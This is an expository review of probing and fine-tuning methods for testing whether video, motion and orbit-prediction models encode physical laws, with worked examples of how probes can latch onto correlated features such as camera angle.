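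The IntPhys result shows that the clean latent already contained information about plausibility. The readout that combined the grid with the size of the changes was right on 79.6% of pairs, and none of 1,000 trials with shuffled labels did as well. This doesn't show that the latent encodes physical laws, since a measure of sudden local change can detect a vanishing object without using any. The transformer probably still makes plausibility much easier to read, as the theory of usable information allows. The readouts that used the size of the changes classified only about 62% of single clips correctly, well below the 81% average that Esmati and colleagues reported for Wan's transformer blocks on IntPhys and a second benchmark.

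A small neural network trained on the same latents from about 290 clips got only 53.9% of pairs right. A more flexible probe can therefore also miss information that is present if it has too little training data.

### Five checks

Ghorbani recommends five checks before anyone concludes that a generator knows more than it shows:

1. Read the model's own clean estimate as carefully as its hidden states, report what each layer adds to it, and plant a known signal to test the method. Neither Kneifl nor Tang and their colleagues compared their probes with a readout of the estimate.
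2. Score samples within the same prompt or scene, and vary the amount of training data. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. Tang and colleagues found a related problem, in that hidden states clustered by which generator had made the video. Probes averaged an AUC of 0.611 on videos from the generator they had trained on and 0.538 on videos from others.
3. Try simple fixed transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a property.
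4. Find out what makes the label vary. In Ghorbani's main data, a probe predicted gravity during flight with an R² of 0.82, but at least three quarters of the labelled frames showed bodies floating with almost no fall. The probe was mostly separating floating bodies from falling ones.
5. When using a probe to stop bad samples early, compare it with a check of the decoded estimate, and report what a perfect detector would save.

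Ghorbani's early-stopping test illustrates the last check. When the 50-step model's estimate showed floating a fifth of the way through generation, the finished motion floated 80% of the time. Stopping those samples early took 3.4–6.7% less computation than checking only finished motions, at the same failure rate. A probe on a layer saved about as much, and a perfect detector would have saved only 6.7–14.9%.

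The study has a single author and mostly concerns two kinds of motion model, which are much smaller than video generators and output joint positions rather than pixels. Ghorbani added the tuned readouts, the jump prompts and MotionDiffuse after seeing the first results, and did not test whether MDM uses the fall-rate information in its layers. The video experiment covered only the clean latent. A closer test of the original claim would record a video generator's hidden states while it makes its own clips and measure how fast a tracked object falls in each finished clip. It would then compare probes on the hidden states with equally careful readouts of the decoded estimate.

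## Newton's law in models that predict orbits

The probes described so far left the network's weights unchanged. Another way to study what a network has learned is to retrain it briefly on a new task and see how it generalises. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a transformer that predicts the paths of planets, and concluded that the transformer had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) replied that the retraining damages what it is meant to measure, and that a linear probe can read the force from the frozen network.

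Under Newton's law, a star of mass m₂ pulls a planet of mass m₁ at distance r with a force Gm₁m₂/r². Kepler had earlier predicted orbits without this law, by fitting ellipses. A network could in principle predict orbits either by computing the force or by fitting ellipses.

The transformer has 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its input lists the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. On new systems, its squared error in predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that nothing moves.

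### The inductive-bias test

A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit many. Vafa and colleagues measured it as follows:

1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its Newtonian state, which consists of the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses.
2. Choose a random linear function of the state and use it to label 100 examples.
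3. Fine-tune a copy of the whole network on these labels, and record its predictions for held-out orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Fit an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, to the same labels.
6. Check whether the network gives similar predictions for the pairs of orbits that the oracle treats as similar.

For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the similarity is

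I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²]

where m is the fine-tuned network and the average runs over the sets of labels. Suppose the state is a single number, equal to 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 for orbits A, B and C, and two sets of labels follow y = s and y = −2s. The oracle's similarity is −(0.01 + 0.04)/2 = −0.025 for A and B, and −(4 + 16)/2 = −10 for A and C. A network that gave A and C nearly equal predictions but separated A from B would be generalising from something other than the state. Vafa and colleagues found that their transformer often made this kind of mistake.

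A linear probe shows that some direction in the hidden states predicts the state, but many other quantities may be just as easy to read. The inductive-bias test shows which of them shape what the network learns from a few labels. It also depends less on how the experimenter labels the state. In Othello, for example, the test depends on whether two games have reached the same board, not on whether the discs are labelled black and white or mine and yours.

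The Othello results also give a reason for caution. The test assigned random yes-or-no labels to boards and used two scores, on which 1 is perfect. A trained transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708 for agreement between games that reach the same board. They scored 0.624 and 0.843, respectively, for telling different boards apart. But after fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the trained network was 95.6% accurate and the untrained one 75.4%. A network that represents similar boards similarly may do badly when their labels are unrelated, but well on tasks where the similarity helps.

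### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the orbit model to output forces. They labelled 1% of the positions of the eight planets in our solar system, which is about 40 labels if each planet's sequence has 500 positions. The model predicted the force vectors poorly.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer on force magnitudes from 9,000 systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was applied to predictions from a nearest-neighbour method that received the true state. They concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

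That conclusion goes too far, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set. The differences between the formulas may only show that the search was unstable. One formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which was never above 0.001, this equals 0.5403 for every planet, so the search had found a constant rather than a strange law of gravity. The finding that the predictions did not follow Newton's law still stands.

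The nearest-neighbour method also received the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from an orbit because a planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass and its pull hardly moves a heavy star. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from each test system. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both visibly moved. Its predictions gave a force proportional to m₁e⁻ʳ, which at least falls with distance but is not Newton's law.

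### Reading the force from the frozen network

In their protocol, PhyIP, Internò and colleagues freeze the network and train one linear probe, with the same weights at every time step, to predict a physical quantity at the next step. They then test the probe on simulations whose settings, such as the star's mass, lie outside the training range.

The table gives their results for the force on a planet. The error is the average percentage error.

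| Readout | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| MLP probe, frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Linear probe, raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

They chose the layer by its score on the test systems, which slightly favours the probe but can't explain the gap between 0.91 and 0.05. Internò and colleagues also criticise high-capacity probes, but the MLP probe did about as well as the linear one. The MLP probe can't have damaged the representation, because it left the network's weights unchanged.

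The failure on Jupiter supports their criticism of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network's force for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if gravity were repulsive. Jupiter's distance from the sun varies by only about 5% either side of its average, so the true force has nearly constant strength and points at the sun. A network that predicts positions accurately has enough information to approximate this force without knowing Newton's law. The failure is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the fine-tuning than of the network not having learned gravity.

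It is less certain that fine-tuning erased the force. Hidden states in the deep layers changed a great deal, and among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15. A linear probe could still recover speed and distance by combining many neurons. Training a new linear probe on the frozen fine-tuned network would test this directly.

The two methods also learned from different data. The linear probe was trained on 10,000 varied trajectories, while the fine-tuning data had a single star mass. Internò and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, twice the highest rate that Vafa and colleagues tried for force vectors and five times the rate they selected. Narrow data or large updates could therefore account for much of the collapse. But narrow data can't explain why Vafa and colleagues failed to recover Newton's law from force magnitudes, because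 the 9,000 systems in that test had varied star masses.

### Energy in simulated fluids

Internò and colleagues also probed networks that predict the next state of a simulated fluid, this time for the fluid's total internal energy. In a turbulent layer of gas, a probe on the frozen network reached a correlation of 0.83 and full fine-tuning reached 0.81, so fine-tuning does not always destroy what a probe can read. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted badly, probes on the frozen networks reached only about 0.2, but fine-tuning reached 0.71. Internò and colleagues reasonably conclude that the fine-tuned network learned the task from the new labels. Fine-tuning an untrained network would show how much a network can learn from those labels alone.

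The success on the gas layer is weaker evidence than it appears, because internal energy there is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole layer, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. The formula recovered from the probe, E ≈ 1.48P, shows that the network preserved the pressure. A linear probe on the raw input reached a correlation of only 0.32, but it had a separate weight for each of the 65,536 input numbers (128 × 128 × 4). The probe on the hidden states used the same few weights at every position and summed the results. A probe of that design on the raw input would need only a weight of 1.5 on pressure to recover the energy.

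For a red supergiant star, the correlation was 0.91 and the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is density and v is the radial velocity. Internò and colleagues defend the second term as a correction for kinetic energy because it has the right units. But their formula search heavily penalised wrong units, so having the right units is no evidence that the term is physically correct.

### Whether a readable force means Newton's law

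The force on a planet is a function of its position and the masses, so a probe may recover it from a network that never computes forces. A correlation of 0.91 also can't identify the law, because 1/r and 1/r³ both have a correlation of 0.99 with 1/r² when distances are spread evenly between 1 and 3. The probe's output may track a different function of distance.

The formulas that Internò and colleagues extracted from the frozen probe leave it unclear whether the model encodes Newton's law. Their preferred formula is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and neither mass appears outside the sine term. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), increases from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.79 at r = 10, whereas gravity weakens with distance. The linear baseline on raw input is also too easy to beat, because the force is a nonlinear function of position. An MLP trained on the positions and an untrained transformer would be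 better baselines.

Internò and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for linear probes. For a network that predicts the next state by adding an update to the current one, they bound the probe's squared error on the change in a quantity by

C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

where ε is the network's prediction error, K measures how nonlinear the quantity is, Var(x) is the spread of the states and Δt is the time step. But if accurate prediction is enough to make a nearly linear quantity readable, a network that fits ellipses should pass as easily as one that computes forces. The orbit transformer also predicts probabilities for bins, which doesn't fit the bound's assumption.

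In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues reported corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, so the force was at least as readable in the 100-position network, which appears to fit ellipses, as in theirs. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues did not use shifted test conditions.

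Rounding the coordinates also makes a long history useful to a network. Each bin is 100/7,000, or about 0.014, astronomical units wide. Over a week, gravity bends Earth's path by about one bin (0.0145 units) and Jupiter's by about 4% of a bin. The network can't measure Jupiter's acceleration from a few rounded positions, but it can estimate it by fitting a curve through hundreds of them.

### Two standards for having learned a law

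Internò and colleagues say a network has learned a law if a fixed linear readout recovers the relevant quantity and still works under new conditions. Vafa and colleagues require the network to apply the law when it learns a new task from a few examples. Both findings could be correct, because a linear probe may be able to recover the force even though fine-tuning on a few labels favours other features.

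The second standard is closer to what people usually mean by understanding a law, but failing the test doesn't prove that the law is absent from the model. Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models from 2025 the positions in an orbit and 10 of 450 force magnitudes, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Models trained on so much physics text can presumably state Newton's law, so they probably failed to identify where to apply it.

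Neither standard shows whether the original network's forecasts depend on the force. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested readout and forecasts separately. In its simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The study varied whether the model received touch and the finger's motion as inputs, and whether it had to predict them. The table gives the R² of a linear probe for stiffness.

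| | Not predicted | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Not an input | −0.03 | 0.47 |
| An input | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Stiffness became readable when the model had to predict touch, but not when it only received touch. The score stayed at −0.01 when the model predicted only the finger's motion. Stiffness barely affects how an object moves, so a model that predicts only future images gains almost nothing by encoding it. Likewise, training a model to predict orbits rewards encoding the force only if doing so improves the predicted positions.

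On recordings from a real robot, a probe recovered the current force with an R² of 0.88 when the model both received and predicted force, and −0.16 when it received force but predicted only visual features. An untrained network scored 0.91. This comparison shows that training kept the force input readable in the first case and made it unreadable in the second.

Tan and colleagues tested forecasts by dividing the effect of a property on predicted motion by its effect in the simulator, so a ratio of 1 is correct. For gliding objects, the ratio for drag was 1.04, even though a linear probe recovered drag much less well than a network trained on the raw observations did. In another model, drag could be read out almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. Reading out a property well is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct forecast.

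### Separating the explanations

Resolving the orbit dispute requires an experiment that gives linear probing and fine-tuning the same labels. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as any procedure that turns a dataset into a prediction function, so their inductive-bias test also applies to a frozen network with a new linear head. Researchers could compare this setup with full fine-tuning, first on a few orbits around one star and then on varied systems, tuning the learning rate for each. They would repeat the same steps with an untrained transformer.

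If fine-tuning overwrites the network's representation of the force, a probe on the frozen network should generalise from the same labels even though the fine-tuned network does not, and a new probe on the fine-tuned network should also fail. If the data are too narrow, probing and fine-tuning should both fail with labels from one star and improve with labels from varied systems. A test for Newton's law in particular would also include labels that follow invented forces, such as 1/r and 1/r³. A network that already computes the true force should need fewer examples to learn 1/r² than to learn either of these.

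Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) built much of the setup for this experiment in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They attached a new linear force head to an orbit transformer, updated the whole network on 25 labels per orbit, and tested it on changed orbits and star masses without further training. Adding a version with the network frozen would give the missing comparison. They also found that improving a physical readout during training doesn't necessarily make long forecasts more reliable, so the experiment should measure the forecasts too. Researchers could also edit the encoded force and check whether the predicted orbit bends by the amount Newton's law implies. They would have to follow the orbit for many steps, because the rounding can hide the effect on any single step.

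## Probes that read a correlated feature instead of the concept

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe on 1,000 video clips to detect whether an object is falling. The camera operators tended to tilt down to follow falling objects, so a falling object coincides with a downward-facing camera 90% of the time.

| | Camera looks down | Camera is level |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 450 | 50 |
| Not falling | 50 | 450 |

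A probe that reads only the camera angle gets 900 of the 1,000 clips right. It also scores about 90% on held-out clips with the same mix, so ordinary cross-validation won't expose it. On the 100 clips where the two features disagree, it is always wrong.

Suppose the hidden state also contains a signal for falling that is right 80% of the time, whatever the camera does. The table compares a probe that reads only the camera with one that reads only this signal.

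| Test clips | Reads camera | Reads falling |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 90% | 80% |
| Equal numbers in all four cells | 50% | 80% |
| The two features coincide 10% of the time | 10% | 80% |
| Only clips where the two features disagree | 0% | 80% |

In the training clips, a lowered camera multiplies the odds of a fall by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the falling signal multiplies them by only 0.8/0.2 = 4. When the two disagree, the best guess follows the camera, so the most accurate probe for these clips ignores the falling signal. Its 90% accuracy overstates how well the model encodes falling, and its failure on new footage would understate it.

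### When the concept alone would be enough

In this example, reading the camera makes the probe more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Their proof applies to probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, which is usually possible when the hidden states have more entries than there are clips.

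For example, let h = (f, c). The sign of f shows whether the object is falling, and c is +1 if the camera looks down and −1 if it is level. The table gives each training clip's distance from the boundary for a probe that reads only f and for one that weights f and c equally.

| Clip | f | c | Distance, f only | Distance, f and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, camera down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Falling, camera level | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
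| Not falling, camera level | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Not falling, camera down | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify every clip correctly, but the second has the larger margin, so training favors it. On a new clip with f = 0.5 and c = −1, the second probe classifies it as "not falling", although f alone gives the right answer.

The same argument applies in general. If a probe reads only the concept, and the correlated feature also predicts the right label for the training examples closest to the probe's boundary, then putting a little weight on that feature moves all of those examples away from the boundary. Other examples may move closer, but they start farther away. When the camera agrees with the concept in 90% of examples, the closest examples are likely to be ones where it agrees, because those are nine times as common.

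### Removing the probe's direction

A probe that reads the wrong feature also spoils experiments that remove its direction from the hidden state. In the example, the probe direction is (1, 1)/√2, and projecting it out changes (f, c) to

((f − c)/2, (c − f)/2)

Suppose a later part of the model reads only the second entry to find the camera angle. In two clips with the camera down, c = 1. The second entry becomes −1 in the clip where f = 3 and 2 in the clip where f = −3, so the model gets the camera angle wrong in the first clip and right in the second. Its answer now depends on falling, which it didn't before the edit. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't undo this mixing and that enough of them can erase everything in the representation.

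Amnesic probing removes a concept from a model's representations and takes a drop in performance as evidence that the model used the concept. To test this inference, Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers not to use a concept by giving them only examples in which it had a single value. One classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing the concept should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

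The contradiction classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's training data, but not otherwise. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that all three classifiers used the concept being probed.

Stopping the removal early can also leave the classifier more reliant on the concept. In an artificial task where the concept and the label agreed 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at the 27th training iteration, a few rounds into the removal. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

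These experiments used text, but the proof concerns vectors, so it also applies to a video model's hidden states. Replacing the probe direction with the encoding direction helped with unrelated noise in the V-JEPA 2 examples, but it doesn't help here. In the 1,000 clips, c averages 0.8 when the object falls and −0.8 when it doesn't, so the difference between the two groups' average hidden states also includes the camera's contribution.

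### Evidence from image classifiers

The usual method for finding a concept activation vector can pick up a correlated feature instead of the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the 2017 paper that introduced the method, suggests training a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, from random pictures. The two sets may differ in many ways besides stripes, and the classifier could use those differences to separate them.

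Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can detect a concept when its positive training examples don't contain it. For horses, for example, they trained a probe on an image classifier's hidden states and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horse pictures. They then trained a second probe using these pictures as positive examples. Across 148 kinds of object, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real object, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Some of the misclassified pictures may show cows or other animals that resemble horses, so the 74% may not come entirely from backgrounds.

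In a second test, which isolates the background better, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural and may disturb the classifier's own features, so part of the drop may not come from the probes.

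A correlation in the training data doesn't always affect a probe. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and two other models did not seem to pick up this correlation, but doesn't explain why. The type of bird may be so easy to read from the models' features that the background adds little.

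### Entangled concepts and locations

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) controlled the correlation between colour and shape by generating pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost identical.

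Entangled vectors can also distort tests of whether a model uses a concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the concept vector raises the model's score for that class. Nicolson and colleagues computed it for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. In the model for which only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score. A step along the red vector is partly a step towards "triangle", so the class score can rise even if the model ignores colour.

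Nicolson and colleagues argue that this model ignored colour, since it recognised all 2,374 pictures of striped triangles in the test set. Many of those triangles weren't red, so the model didn't need red to recognise them. But if only triangles were red in the test set too, a model that used red as extra evidence for a triangle would also have made no mistakes. Testing the model on striped red squares would show whether it used red this way.

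A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Vectors trained on pictures with stripes on the left had near-zero weights for the right side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", these vectors got high TCAV scores, while vectors trained on stripes on the right often scored no better than random ones. If the object usually appears in the same part of the frame, a probe on flattened video tokens could similarly learn to detect movement only in that part.

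Nicolson and colleagues also examined a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. Probes for medical features of the skin reached 60–75% accuracy, while probes for accidental features of the photograph, such as a ruler or dark corners, reached 80–90%. As in the falling example, the accidental features were easier to read. If rulers appear more often beside irregular lesions, a probe trained to detect irregularity may detect the ruler instead.

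### What an average over frames can hide

A correlated feature may match the concept in most frames but not at the moment that matters. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, therefore examined hidden states separately for each kind of event. They trained three types of network to predict the paths of simulated objects over eight frames from their positions and velocities in the previous eight, without video. A third of the 900 sequences showed free motion, a third collisions and a third occlusions, in which an object passes out of sight.

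In the collision sequences, objects touched for an average of only 1.5 frames out of 30. A probe that always answers "no contact" would be right on 95% of the frames in these sequences and about 98% of all frames. Accuracy averaged over all frames could therefore be high even if a probe missed every collision, though Liu and Chen don't compare their results with such averages.

A linear probe identified the type of sequence perfectly (F1 = 1.00) in every network. The networks' input didn't indicate whether an object was visible, so the probe had to distinguish occlusion from free motion by the objects' paths alone. The simulator may give each type its own typical positions and speeds, which the probe could use to tell them apart. A probe on the raw positions and velocities would test this, but Liu and Chen don't report one.

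Changes within a sequence are more informative, because the output of a probe that detects only the starting layout should not change later. In one type of network, the score for contact rose around the moment of contact, and the score for hidden objects rose when an object disappeared. But objects that touch are also close together, so the contact score might measure distance. Sequences in which the objects narrowly miss each other would distinguish contact from closeness.

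Liu and Chen also found that removing the probe's contact direction raised the prediction error during contact by 0.0032, compared with about 0.0014 for a random direction. Removing the direction for hidden objects raised the error by 0.0071 while an object was out of sight, less than the roughly 0.0085 for a random direction. Only the contact result suggests that the networks depend specifically on what the probe reads, which could still be distance rather than contact.

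### Balanced data and matched pairs

One remedy is to balance the training data. Keeping 50 clips from each cell of the falling example removes the correlation between the camera and falling, but it discards 800 of the 1,000 clips. Giving the 100 clips that go against the correlation nine times the weight of the others keeps all the data, but the probe then depends heavily on those 100 clips.

Balancing works only for features that the researcher has thought of. Balancing the concept against five other yes-or-no features requires 2⁶ = 64 cells. Equal counts also don't remove the margin problem. The four-clip example has one clip in every cell, and the probe still puts half its weight on the camera.

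Matched pairs, as in IntPhys and Minimal Video Pairs, control many features at once by keeping most of the scene the same. But they can't separate the concept from a feature that always changes with it, such as the abrupt change in the picture when an object vanishes.

### Testing where the features disagree

Researchers can leave the training data unchanged and report accuracy separately for each cell. This exposes the camera probe, but the estimates for the smallest cells are imprecise. A test set of 200 clips with the original mix has only 20 in which the features disagree, so an accuracy near 50% on those 20 has a standard error of about 11 points.

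A low score on those clips could also mean that they are harder. Kumar and colleagues correct for this with a spuriousness score,

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

where A is the probe's accuracy on the disagreeing clips and A* is the accuracy of a "clean" probe on the same clips. The clean probe trains only on clips with one camera angle, so it can't learn the correlation. If A is 20% and A* is 80%, then ψ = 0.75. However, a clean probe for falling would have only 50 positive examples if it used the level-camera clips. Its own accuracy might be low for that reason, which would make the ordinary probe look better than it is.

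Results from V-JEPA 2 show why the cells need separate scores. Hristov and colleagues tested the model on clips with a platform and a gap, classifying a clip as impossible when the model's prediction error exceeded a fixed threshold. Balanced accuracy was 80.7% over the gap but 27.1% over the platform, because stopping produced the higher average error in both. The threshold flagged every ordinary landing on the platform as impossible. The overall balanced accuracy of 53.9% could therefore be misread as a weak signal for impossibility.

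This remedy also requires a label for the correlated feature. It can't reveal a feature that nobody has labelled.

### Probing for the suspected feature

A researcher who suspects that a probe for falling relies on the camera angle can train a second linear probe to predict the angle from the same hidden states. If the second probe is well fitted and still can't predict the angle, the first is unlikely to rely on it. Success is only weak evidence that the first probe relies on the angle, because the hidden states can encode the angle without that probe using it.

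*Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses the labels to predict the hidden state, the reverse of an ordinary probe. It removes one label at a time and measures how much worse the prediction becomes, and it tests this method on language and speech models. In a video model, if removing the "falling" label doesn't worsen the prediction when the camera angle is still included, then "falling" adds nothing that this readout can detect.

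The comparison still depends on the clips where the features disagree. If the two labels agree on 90% of the 1,000 clips, their correlation is 0.8. A linear regression then estimates each label's separate contribution about as precisely as it would from 1,000 × (1 − 0.8²) = 360 clips with uncorrelated labels. A feature left out of the comparison, such as motion blur, could still account for the contribution credited to falling.

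### New environments

Testing a probe in new environments can expose correlations that testing in a single environment misses, as *CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) shows. In its simulation, a puck strikes a box of unknown mass and friction. A linear readout receives features from two complete clips of the box sliding and from a third clip that stops at contact, and predicts how far the box will slide in the third. The table gives R² with a fixed camera and plain scene, then with the camera, lighting and clutter changing from clip to clip.

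| Features | Fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.977 | 0.476 |
| Puck speed only | 0.524 | 0.514 |

With a fixed camera, each distance on the table always produces the same pattern of pixels, so even an untrained network preserves it. Once the camera moves, the readout has to separate the box's motion from the change of view. Mehta and Baviskar trained a new readout for each setting, so the lower scores don't show how a readout trained with the fixed camera would do in the varied scenes. The objects also looked smaller in those scenes, which may explain part of the drop.

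The scene also affected a test of whether the readout uses mass. When Mehta and Baviskar removed the probe directions for mass from the raw pixels, R² fell by 0.001 in the fixed scene and 0.350 in the varied one. They suspect that the readout relies on how far the box slid in the first two clips rather than its mass. Heavier boxes slide less far, so removing the mass directions may also have removed information about slide distance.

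Testing a probe in new environments doesn't expose a correlation that holds in all of them. If every camera is upright, falling objects always move down the frame, so a probe that reads only downward motion passes as a probe for falling in every scene. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that more varied data may not remove correlations caused by unobserved factors. Grouped cross-validation, as in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, also doesn't expose correlations that all the groups share.

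### Rendering the same event twice

A researcher can use a simulator to break the correlation by rendering the same fall with the camera level and with it pointing down, then check whether the probe's output changes. In the four-clip example, the equal-weight probe changes its score as much when c goes from −1 to 1 as when f does, even though a probe for falling should respond only to f. Pairs that differ only in whether the object falls also give an estimate of the encoding direction that doesn't include the camera angle.

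It is hard to change only one thing at a time. Tilting the camera moves the object within the frame and may hide part of its path. In the test by Hristov and colleagues, the platform and the gap also differed in their shadows and in how much of the ball they hid. A change can also be too small. Mehta and Baviskar found that in 13 of the 20 combinations of task and property in an earlier benchmark of theirs, changing the property altered the simulated outcome by less than 0.0001, so there was almost no physical difference for a model to detect.

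Kumar and colleagues note that edited pairs can only correct for the variations they include. Pairs rendered without motion blur, for example, can't show whether a probe relies on blur in real footage. A probe that passes in simulation therefore still needs testing on real clips in which the usual correlation between falling and camera angle doesn't hold.
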